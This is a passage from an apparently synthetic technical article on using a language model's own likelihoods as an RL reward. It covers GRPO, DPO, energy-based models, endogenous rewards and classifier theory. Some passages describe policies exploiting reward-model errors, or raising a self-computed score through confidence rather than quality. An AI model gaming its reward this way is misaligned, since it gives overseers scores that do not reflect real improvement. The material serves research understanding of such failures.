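# Can a policy's own likelihoods serve as a trustworthy reward signal?

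## What does it mean to use a policy's likelihood as a reward?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities it computes. Most models first learn to imitate a huge body of human text and are then trained with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward usually comes from people's judgements or from a program that can check the answer. Several research groups have instead tried using the probability the model assigns to its own answer, or another number computed from its probabilities.

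### From next-token probabilities to a likelihood

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that a response actually contains gives the likelihood of that response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

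Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The policy is $\pi$, which Lambert (2025) defines in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a probability distribution over possible completions. The policy is the language model itself; the term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

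Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "It is Paris", with token probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The likelihood is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a likelihood of about 2 in 100 trillion, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The log-likelihood of the 300-token answer is about −31.6. A similar 600-token answer gets −63.2, which is twice as bad only because the answer is longer. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that particular gap, and many of the rewards below do so.

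Likelihood starts out as a measure of how typical a text is. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate its training text by raising that text's log-likelihood. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective gives every token the same weight, regardless of the quality of the surrounding text. Typical text and good text overlap, but the objective doesn't ensure that typical text is good.

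### Where rewards come from, and why people want a cheaper one

A reward is a single number, $r(x, y)$, assigned to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its output becomes the reward. When a program can check the response, as with numerical answers in mathematics or code that must pass tests, the result of the check can be the reward.

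Both routes are expensive, and neither works for every task. According to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the preference route needs extensive human annotation, and the checking route needs expert solutions or thorough test suites. Long proofs and open-ended writing often have no automatic checker, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill that gap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that reliable labels become hard to get once models match or exceed experts in a field.

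The policy's own likelihood has none of these drawbacks. Training already computes the token probabilities, so reusing them as a score takes almost no extra computation, and they are available for prompts in any domain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model cannot learn from itself something it does not contain, but argue that training on its likelihoods could still help. Computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, while finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case (no known efficient method solves every case). A policy may therefore seldom produce the answers it scores highest. Training on the score would make those answers easier to reach, which improves the policy only if they are good.

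### The KL penalty

Training rarely maximises the reward alone. The usual objective subtracts a term for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a fixed copy of the policy, normally the one from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

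The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the policy and reference agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on; without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

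The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the best policy is the reference, reweighted towards high reward. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward. For other responses, the penalty can still allow large changes in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by one point, the better one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 70 billion times as likely at $\beta = 0.04$. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but a small penalty evidently gives little protection against a wrong reward.

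Some recent recipes omit the penalty. Wang and colleagues' survey cites as examples OLMo 3, an open model with a fully published training process, and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral. Both rely on answers that a program can verify, which gives the policy less room to exploit a mistaken score. A reward computed from the policy's own probabilities is not verified in this way.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

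Most of the experiments on self-scoring use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and then credit a response for beating the prediction. GRPO replaces that network with a simple average. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each:

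$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ then gets the weight $A_i$. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and a zero advantage has no effect. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can raise the objective by changing a token's probability, and subtracts the KL penalty separately. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and $\beta = 0.04$; Zhao and colleagues used 7 samples and $\beta = 0.005$ in their main experiments.

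In a made-up example, a policy samples four answers with log-likelihoods of −12, −13, −15 and −20, and only the last is correct. A checker would give rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages would be about −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for the right one. With log-likelihood as the reward, the advantages are about +0.97, +0.65, 0 and −1.62, so the update pushes hardest against the only correct answer.

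GRPO needs a score that separates good and bad answers to the same question. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever all the answers to one prompt have in common, so a score that perfectly separates easy questions from hard ones may still be useless. When a checker finds every answer in a group wrong, all advantages are zero and the group produces no update. Log-likelihoods almost never tie, so using them as the reward produces an update even when every answer is wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation gives even trivial differences full weight.

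Using a policy's likelihood as a reward, as in self-scored training, means computing the weight $A_i$ from the same probabilities that this update is about to change. Ordinarily, $A_i$ comes from outside the policy. Log-probabilities appear in the update whatever the reward is, because training changes the policy by changing them.

### Four signals that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject use at least four different quantities, sometimes under overlapping names.

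| Signal | Score | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | None |
| Confidence statistics | Negative entropy: $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$<br>Self-certainty: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$ | None |
| Likelihood ratio | $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | Whatever feedback turned the reference model into the policy |
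| Likelihood of a reference answer | $\log \pi(a^{*} \mid x, z)$ | The answer $a^{*}$ |

Raw likelihood is the simplest of these, and Huang and colleagues base their theory on it. Its length-averaged version is often called "trajectory-level entropy", for example in *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), although it is a log-likelihood, not an entropy. The reward also depends on which copy of the policy does the scoring. Huang and colleagues use the frozen starting model, so the reward for a given response never changes. Zhao and colleagues score with the current policy, so the reward changes during training.

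Confidence statistics depend on the whole next-token distribution, not on which token the policy picked. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. The log-probability is −0.11 if the response continues with "Paris" and −2.30 if it continues with "Lyon". The entropy $H$, which measures how spread out the distribution is, equals 0.33 in both cases. Self-certainty measures the distribution's distance from $U$, the uniform distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Because $U$ weights all tokens equally, the score depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely tokens are. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy. The practical difference may be modest, because Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that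 rewarding self-certainty, negative entropy or length-averaged log-likelihood always lowers the policy's entropy.

Unlike raw likelihood, the log-likelihood ratio between a policy and its reference reflects only what changed during training. Before any training, the two models are identical and the log-ratio is zero for every response. If the training used human preferences, the log-ratio contains some information about them, which is why some researchers use it as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same difference of log-probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$, as the usual per-token estimate of the KL penalty. The quantity therefore acts as a penalty when a policy is being trained on a separate reward, but as the reward itself when a finished policy is used to judge responses.

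When a dataset supplies a reference answer $a^{*}$, the policy scores that answer instead of its own. It writes a chain of reasoning $z$, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to $a^{*}$. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this requires only one pass of the network over $a^{*}$, with no checker or sampled answer. The probability of reproducing a long reference answer word for word is practically zero, so taking the logarithm keeps the numbers usable. This method removes the need for a checker but still requires labels.

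### Three tests for a trustworthy reward

"Trustworthy" can mean many things. Here it means that a score passes three tests.

The ranking test checks whether better responses get higher scores than worse responses to the same prompt. "Better" means correct if the prompt has a correct answer, and preferred by people if it doesn't. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order. Random guessing would get 50%. A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and still rank responses badly.

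The unfamiliar-text test is whether the same ordering holds on prompts and responses unlike those the policy has learned from. Reinforcement learning makes unfamiliar text unavoidable, since a policy that improves will write things it did not write before. One warning comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where training on a confidence reward for code cut one measure of success on competition mathematics from 76.7% to 60.0% within 25 steps.

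The training-pressure test, the hardest of the three, is whether the ordering holds while the policy trains to raise the score. Any imperfect reward has trouble with this test, because optimisation favours responses that score higher than their quality warrants. The policy can also raise a self-computed score by becoming more confident in the answers it already gives, without improving them. He and colleagues tried five such rewards, and performance rose and then fell with every one.

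A score that passes only the ranking test can still be used to select answers. For example, someone can sample fifty answers from a fixed policy and keep the one with the highest likelihood. Using the same score as a reward relies on it much more heavily, because training then changes the policy to increase the score.

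## Why might a likelihood contain a reward at all?

The best theoretical argument for using likelihood as a reward comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The formula for the ideal policy under this kind of training can be solved for the reward. On this view, a trained policy's probabilities contain a record of what training rewarded. Later papers apply the idea to single tokens, and one extends it to ordinary next-token training, which uses no preference data. The algebra is sound, but it gives no reason to think that the recovered reward is the intended one.

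### Energy-based models and the partition function

An energy-based model gives every whole output a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, write it for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as

$$p_R(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp R(x,y')$$

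The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones, so the energy is $-R$. The partition function $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. A response that scores one point more than another is always about 2.7 times as likely.

Almost any function can serve as the score, but computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for text. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin et al., 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so $Z(x)$ has about $10^{188}$ terms. Autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time, only need to sum over the vocabulary at each step.

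Every language model is trivially an energy-based model, because we can define $R$ as the log-likelihood, which makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1. So calling the log-likelihood a score adds nothing. To argue that a likelihood contains a reward, we need a case where the reward came first and the probabilities followed from it.

### From a reward to a policy and back

KL-penalised training is such a case. Splitting its objective for a single prompt into two parts shows where the optimum given earlier comes from:

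$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{*})$$

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

Writing out both KL terms as averages of logarithms confirms the equality. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the trained policy, so the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^{*}$. This optimum is an energy-based model whose score is $r/\beta$ plus the reference log-probability. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning on a language model as distillation, in which training moves a token-by-token model towards an energy-based model that nobody can sample from directly.

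Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is unknown, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that comparisons don't need it. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

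$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy so that this formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The update gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The finished policy is also an implicit reward model, with the likelihood ratio as its score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form excludes no important rewards, because under mild assumptions every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model equals such a ratio for some policy,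 apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt.

A small example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training changes the probabilities of two responses as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Raw log-likelihood | $\beta$ × likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | +0.110 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.018 |

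B has the higher raw likelihood, but the likelihood ratio favours A by about 0.128, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a 53% chance that people prefer A. The rankings differ because raw likelihood also depends on how likely A and B were under the reference model. Before training, B was six times as likely as A, a gap of 1.79 in log-probability. Training shifted this gap by 1.28 in A's favour, which was too little to put A ahead. With the same reward gap and $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal shift would be 2.56, and A would also have the higher raw likelihood. When the reference model favours the lower-reward option, raw likelihood ranks the pair by reward only if the reward gap divided by $\beta$ is larger than the reference model's log-probability gap.

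Actual DPO runs show the same split between the two scores. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that the likelihood ratio of the preferred responses fell during training, although the margin over the rejected responses grew. They had first fine-tuned the reference model, as is common. The log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, so it must drop below zero once the policy moves. If the reference has learned to imitate the preferred responses, those responses lose likelihood too. Anyone who looked only at raw likelihood would conclude that training was making the good answers worse.

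DPO produces good policies. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. This measures how well the policy writes. Ranking text from other sources is a different task, and Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models often generalise worse at it than explicit ones.

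### What the logits contain

DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* repeats it token by token. The state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and appending the token gives the next state $s'$. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this setting, the Q-function, which is the total reward to expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The version for KL-penalised training is "soft", because it replaces the maximum over next tokens with a smooth average that counts all of them:

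$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, with $V(s') = 0$ once the response has ended. The best policy is $\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta\big)$. This formula is a softmax, which every language model also uses to turn its logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) into probabilities. So the logits of any language model can be treated as $Q$.

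A logit read this way combines the reward for its token with the value of everything that could come next. Consider a made-up model, with no reference term and $\beta = 1$, that can write only three responses. Two begin with "Yes" and score 1 each, and one begins with "No" and scores 1.5. The "No" response is the most likely, at 45%, against 27% for each of the others. But the model begins with "Yes" 55% of the time, because the probabilities of the two "Yes" responses add up. Picking the most likely token at each step would therefore miss the highest-scoring response.

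Summing the per-token rewards over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $V$ of the prompt plus $\beta$ times the likelihood ratio of the whole response. The token-level derivation therefore agrees with DPO, and it also suggests reading the ratio one token at a time. *From r to Q* tried this by comparing a correct summary of a post about a job offer with a version that changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO policy's per-token scores differed mainly at the altered words, although the policy had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging but rests on a few hand-picked examples.

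The same paper tests this more quantitatively with beam search, which approximately finds the likeliest response by keeping several of the likeliest partial responses, or beams, at each step. Under the ideal policy, the likeliest response is the one with the highest reward plus $\beta$ times the reference log-probability. On summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts, using five beams raised a DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. Using more made the summaries extremely long and lowered the win rate. The likelihood was informative up to a point, but wider search then found responses that were likely for reasons other than quality. A model trained with PPO showed the same pattern, with the decline starting after two beams.

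### What the bijection proves

Blondel and colleagues, whose paper dates from 2025 and whose revision appeared in May 2026, start from the chain rule of probability instead of from preferences. An autoregressive model has a local score $q(s,y)$ for each next token, which is its logit. An energy-based model can spread its whole-response score over the tokens as immediate rewards $r(s,y)$, or put all of it on the last token. The two produce identical distributions when

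$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V_q(s \oplus y), \qquad V_q(s) = \log \sum_{j} \exp q(s,j)$$

where $s \oplus y$ is the text after adding token $y$, and the value term vanishes for the token that ends the response. This is the soft Bellman equation again, with the reference model absorbed into the reward. The mapping is a bijection: each reward function gives exactly one set of logits, and each set of logits gives exactly one reward function. The value of the prompt, $V_q(x)$, equals the logarithm of the partition function.

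Converting logits to rewards takes time proportional to the length of the response, but converting rewards to logits takes exponential time because it requires summing over all possible continuations. Training on examples makes this second conversion unnecessary. Blondel and colleagues prove that fitting a logit-based or a reward-based model to the same data by maximum likelihood leads to the same minimum loss. In principle, then, a model trained only to predict the next token can account for what comes later in a sentence.

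The proof works in "function space", which amounts to giving the model a separate adjustable entry for every possible context. Real networks are approximations, and for them there is an error bound. If $q^{*}$ is the exact set of logits for an energy-based model and $T$ is the maximum response length, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_q \Vert p_R) \le 2T \max_{s,y}\,\lvert q^{*}(s,y) - q(s,y)\rvert$$

For 300 tokens and a worst-case logit error of 0.01, the bound allows an average gap in log-probability of 6, or a factor of about 400. Real errors may partly cancel, so the true gap could be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak for long responses. Blondel and colleagues confirmed the theory on synthetic models small enough to compute the partition function exactly. The two kinds of model reached the same loss along nearly the same path. The researchers acknowledge that an autoregressive network has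 the harder task, because it must estimate the value of all possible continuations from the preceding tokens alone, and that their equivalence result does not account for errors in real training.

The logits also include an arbitrary offset, since adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, used this offset to store an energy, with a training objective designed for the purpose, and reported better language modelling and translation. Ordinary next-token training doesn't determine the offsets. They cancel when one adds up the rewards of a whole response, except for a part that depends on the prompt, but they affect the reward of any single token.

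### The claim that next-token training is enough

DPO needs preference data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that a usable reward is already present in any model trained on next-token prediction. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. In 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already connected one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, to maximum-likelihood training with an extra regularising term. Li and colleagues show that the logits of a trained model solve an offline version of the problem. Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward then gives what they call the endogenous reward:

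$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'), \qquad \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, normally 1. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, $V(x)$ cancels and only the raw log-likelihood is left, so the endogenous reward ranks whole responses exactly as raw likelihood does. Li and colleagues likewise explain that responses frequent in the training data receive higher rewards.

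Their guarantees assume that the training text comes from an expert who is optimal for the true reward, apart from some deliberate randomness. Under that assumption, the preference probabilities implied by the model differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha T \varepsilon / 2$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 300-token response with $\alpha = 1$, this bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.0067. In the other theorem, training on the endogenous reward changes the upper bound on the loss from one that grows with the square of the response length to one that grows in proportion to the length. Because both are upper bounds, the lower one doesn't prove that the trained policy is better.

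There is a deeper problem with the promised improvement. The derivation assumes an objective that adds a bonus for entropy. With $\alpha = 1$, expected log-likelihood plus entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \hat\pi)$$

which is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The starting model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward. Training can change it only by dropping or weakening the entropy bonus, which moves probability towards the responses that were likeliest to begin with. That those responses are better is something the theorem gets from its assumption about the expert. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that a second round of training would add nothing.

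Their experiments are more favourable than this might suggest. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score pairs of responses from RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly. The trained reward model is the one with the highest average in their comparison. The verdict method asks the same Qwen model whether a response is good.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
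|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Trained reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Verdict in words | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

Matching the average of a dedicated reward model without any further training is impressive. However, the successes are in chat and safety. The results are close to guessing for maths, code and the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. The Qwen model is also a poor test of the central claim, because its developers had already trained it on preference data after pretraining.

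In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed the prompt's instructions to describe different audiences. On academic data, the score identified the preferred response 76.9% of the time with instructions for an academic audience, but 30.4% of the time with instructions for entertainment. They take this as evidence that people can steer the judge. The result is equally consistent with likelihood measuring what is typical, since a prompt about academic writing makes academic text more probable.

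They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the endogenous reward, using a frozen copy of the model to compute it. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better mathematics. Some of it could have come from tidier output alone, since in the example they print, the untrained model starts producing nonsense and Python code partway through a solution and the trained one doesn't.

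More seriously, none of these experiments used the score from the theory. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they gave early tokens more weight because those tokens influence later ones. In the mathematics training, each token counted 5% less than the one before. The first 60 tokens of a long response therefore carry about 95% of the weight, and the final answer of a solution several hundred tokens long has almost none. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% per token until it reached 3% of the first token's weight. Unequal weights also stop the value terms from cancelling, so the score again depends on the arbitrary constants in the logits. The experiments show that some weighted statistic of the logits can be useful, but they don't test whether the log-likelihood of a whole response is a good reward.

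### Every policy is optimal for some reward

*From r to Q* concludes from the algebra that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". For a model trained on thousands of pages of false medical advice, the same derivation gives a reward under which false medical advice is the best thing to write. Since the construction works for both good and bad policies, the fact that it works isn't evidence that a policy is good.

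The argument that a likelihood contains a reward depends on an assumption about where the text came from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that the endogenous reward requires near-optimal expert demonstrations as training data. Web text does not meet this requirement. When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues gave the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to describe the misconception without repeating it in half its answers. If 60% of the training text on some question repeats the error and 40% has the truth, a perfect imitator gives the error the higher endogenous reward, by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. More data and a better network would only bring the model closer to this result.

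Some later work overlooks the assumption. *LC-ERD* (2026) proves the same identity between logits and Q-functions and concludes that pretraining builds a reward that reflects the data's logical consistency. But the proof doesn't depend on the data being consistent. It shows that the logits fit the text, and they would fit inconsistent text just as well.

The choice of reference model causes a similar ambiguity. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gave A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.5. Measured against the reference model, A has the higher reward by 0.128. The endogenous reward in effect uses a uniform reference, in which every response starts out equally likely, and this gives B the higher reward by 0.051. Both calculations are valid and use the same final policy. Only the training history can show which reference is right, and the final policy's probabilities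 don't record that history. DPO has an advantage here because its training starts from a known reference and the change comes from people's choices.

### What a whole-sequence score adds

Even as a measure of typical text, likelihood has gaps that a score for the whole sequence can fill. The evidence comes from residual energy-based models, which leave a language model fixed and learn a correction to it:

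$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x)\exp(-E(x))$$

The formula has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, with the language model as the reference and $-E$ in place of $r/\beta$. Deng and colleagues trained $E$ as a classifier that separates human text from text written by the language model. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the best $-E$ is the log-probability of the text under the true distribution minus its log-probability under the language model. If the language model had learned the true distribution perfectly, the classifier could only guess, and the correction $-E$ would be zero.

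*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers could reliably recognise continuations written by language models, typically 20 or 40 tokens long. Recognition worked best when the classifier had access to the language model's training data, and it improved with larger classifiers and longer continuations. The bijection implies that an autoregressive model could have captured whatever the classifiers were using, but in practice these models had not.

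The correction was also useful. Deng and colleagues drew several continuations from the language model and then chose among them at random, favouring those with low energy. Human judges significantly preferred the results to ordinary samples. The combined model also predicted held-out text better than the language models they compared it with, including purely autoregressive ones with as many parameters as the language model and classifier together. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), a review, describes being able to make this comparison as perhaps the main contribution of the work, since the partition function usually prevents it. The language models were small by current standards, so the size of the gap may differ for newer ones.

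The gains came from new information, because the classifier was trained to distinguish human text from the model's own. It learned to recognise human text whether or not the text was good, so a fluent human error would still get a low energy. The classifier was also reliable only on text similar to its training data. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which random changes to the text could mislead such a classifier. This matters little when a fixed language model proposes every candidate, but a policy trained to lower the energy could shift towards text that the classifier misjudges.

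## When does modelling the text rank better than modelling the label?

Residual energy-based models use a classifier to correct a language model, but language models can also act as classifiers. We can fit one model to good responses and another to bad ones, then classify a new response by which model gives it the higher likelihood. The alternative is to train a network to output "good" or "bad" directly. Statisticians have compared these two approaches since the 1970s, and their work helps explain what a likelihood ratio measures.

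### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Let $u$ be an input, such as a document, and $c$ its class. A discriminative classifier learns $p(c \mid u)$ directly. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, $p(u \mid c)$, and how common each class is, $p(c)$. It then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(u \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

Naive Bayes is the simplest generative classifier. It describes a document by $n$ features, such as whether each word on a list appears, and assumes that the features are independent within each class. Training is mostly counting. If "refund" appears in 30 of 100 complaints, its probability in a complaint is about 0.3. To choose between two classes, the classifier adds up the evidence from each feature:

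$$\log \frac{p(c=1 \mid u)}{p(c=0 \mid u)} = \log \frac{p(c=1)}{p(c=0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(u_i \mid c=1)}{p(u_i \mid c=0)}$$

Logistic regression, the standard discriminative counterpart, also sums a weighted contribution from each feature, but it fits all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible.

Naive Bayes double-counts evidence when features overlap. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, and each is four times as common in business news as in sports news. Together they favour business by a factor of 4, but naive Bayes multiplies the two factors and gets 16. If the rest of an article favours sports by a factor of 8, sports is the better guess, but naive Bayes picks business. More data doesn't help, because the counts are already right. Logistic regression can avoid the error by giving each word half the weight.

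Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression and naive Bayes as the training set grows. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because both draw a linear boundary and logistic regression finds the best one. But to get close to that error rate, it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$, the number of features. Naive Bayes can get close to its own final error rate, which is usually worse, with a number proportional to $\log n$. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the number of examples needed by a thousand for logistic regression but only doubles it for naive Bayes.

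Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates each probability from a separate count. The chance that a given estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples make up for many more features. The proof assumes that no class or feature has a probability too close to 0 or 1, and that a constant fraction of the features carry information about the class. It also assumes that the total score is rarely near zero, where small errors in the estimates could flip the decision. This last condition holds for independent features and for some kinds of correlated ones.

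Ng and Jordan found roughly the predicted pattern on 15 small datasets: naive Bayes did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly where the dataset was too small to tell whether it would with more data.

Their analysis assumed that logistic regression minimises its error rate directly, but in practice it minimises a smooth substitute, the logistic loss. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, proved the same $\log n$ and $n$ rates for the logistic loss and for any fixed number of classes. They also tested both classifiers on features from pre-trained image networks. Naive Bayes always approached its limit faster than logistic regression, and the two regimes appeared when the networks had been trained on labelled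 images.

The $\log n$ result doesn't apply to language models, because the speed comes from the independence assumption rather than from modelling the inputs. Ng and Jordan make this point about an older analysis by Efron, in which the generative classifier also had to estimate how every pair of features varies together. That classifier needs at least about $n$ examples, so it can't learn much faster than logistic regression. A language model assumes even less independence, since it conditions every token on all the previous ones.

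### The comparison with transformers

Experiments therefore have to settle whether two regimes exist for modern networks. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 2,835 text classifiers from scratch, using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The classifiers covered nine datasets, seven amounts of training data from 128 examples upwards, three model sizes, five methods and three random seeds.

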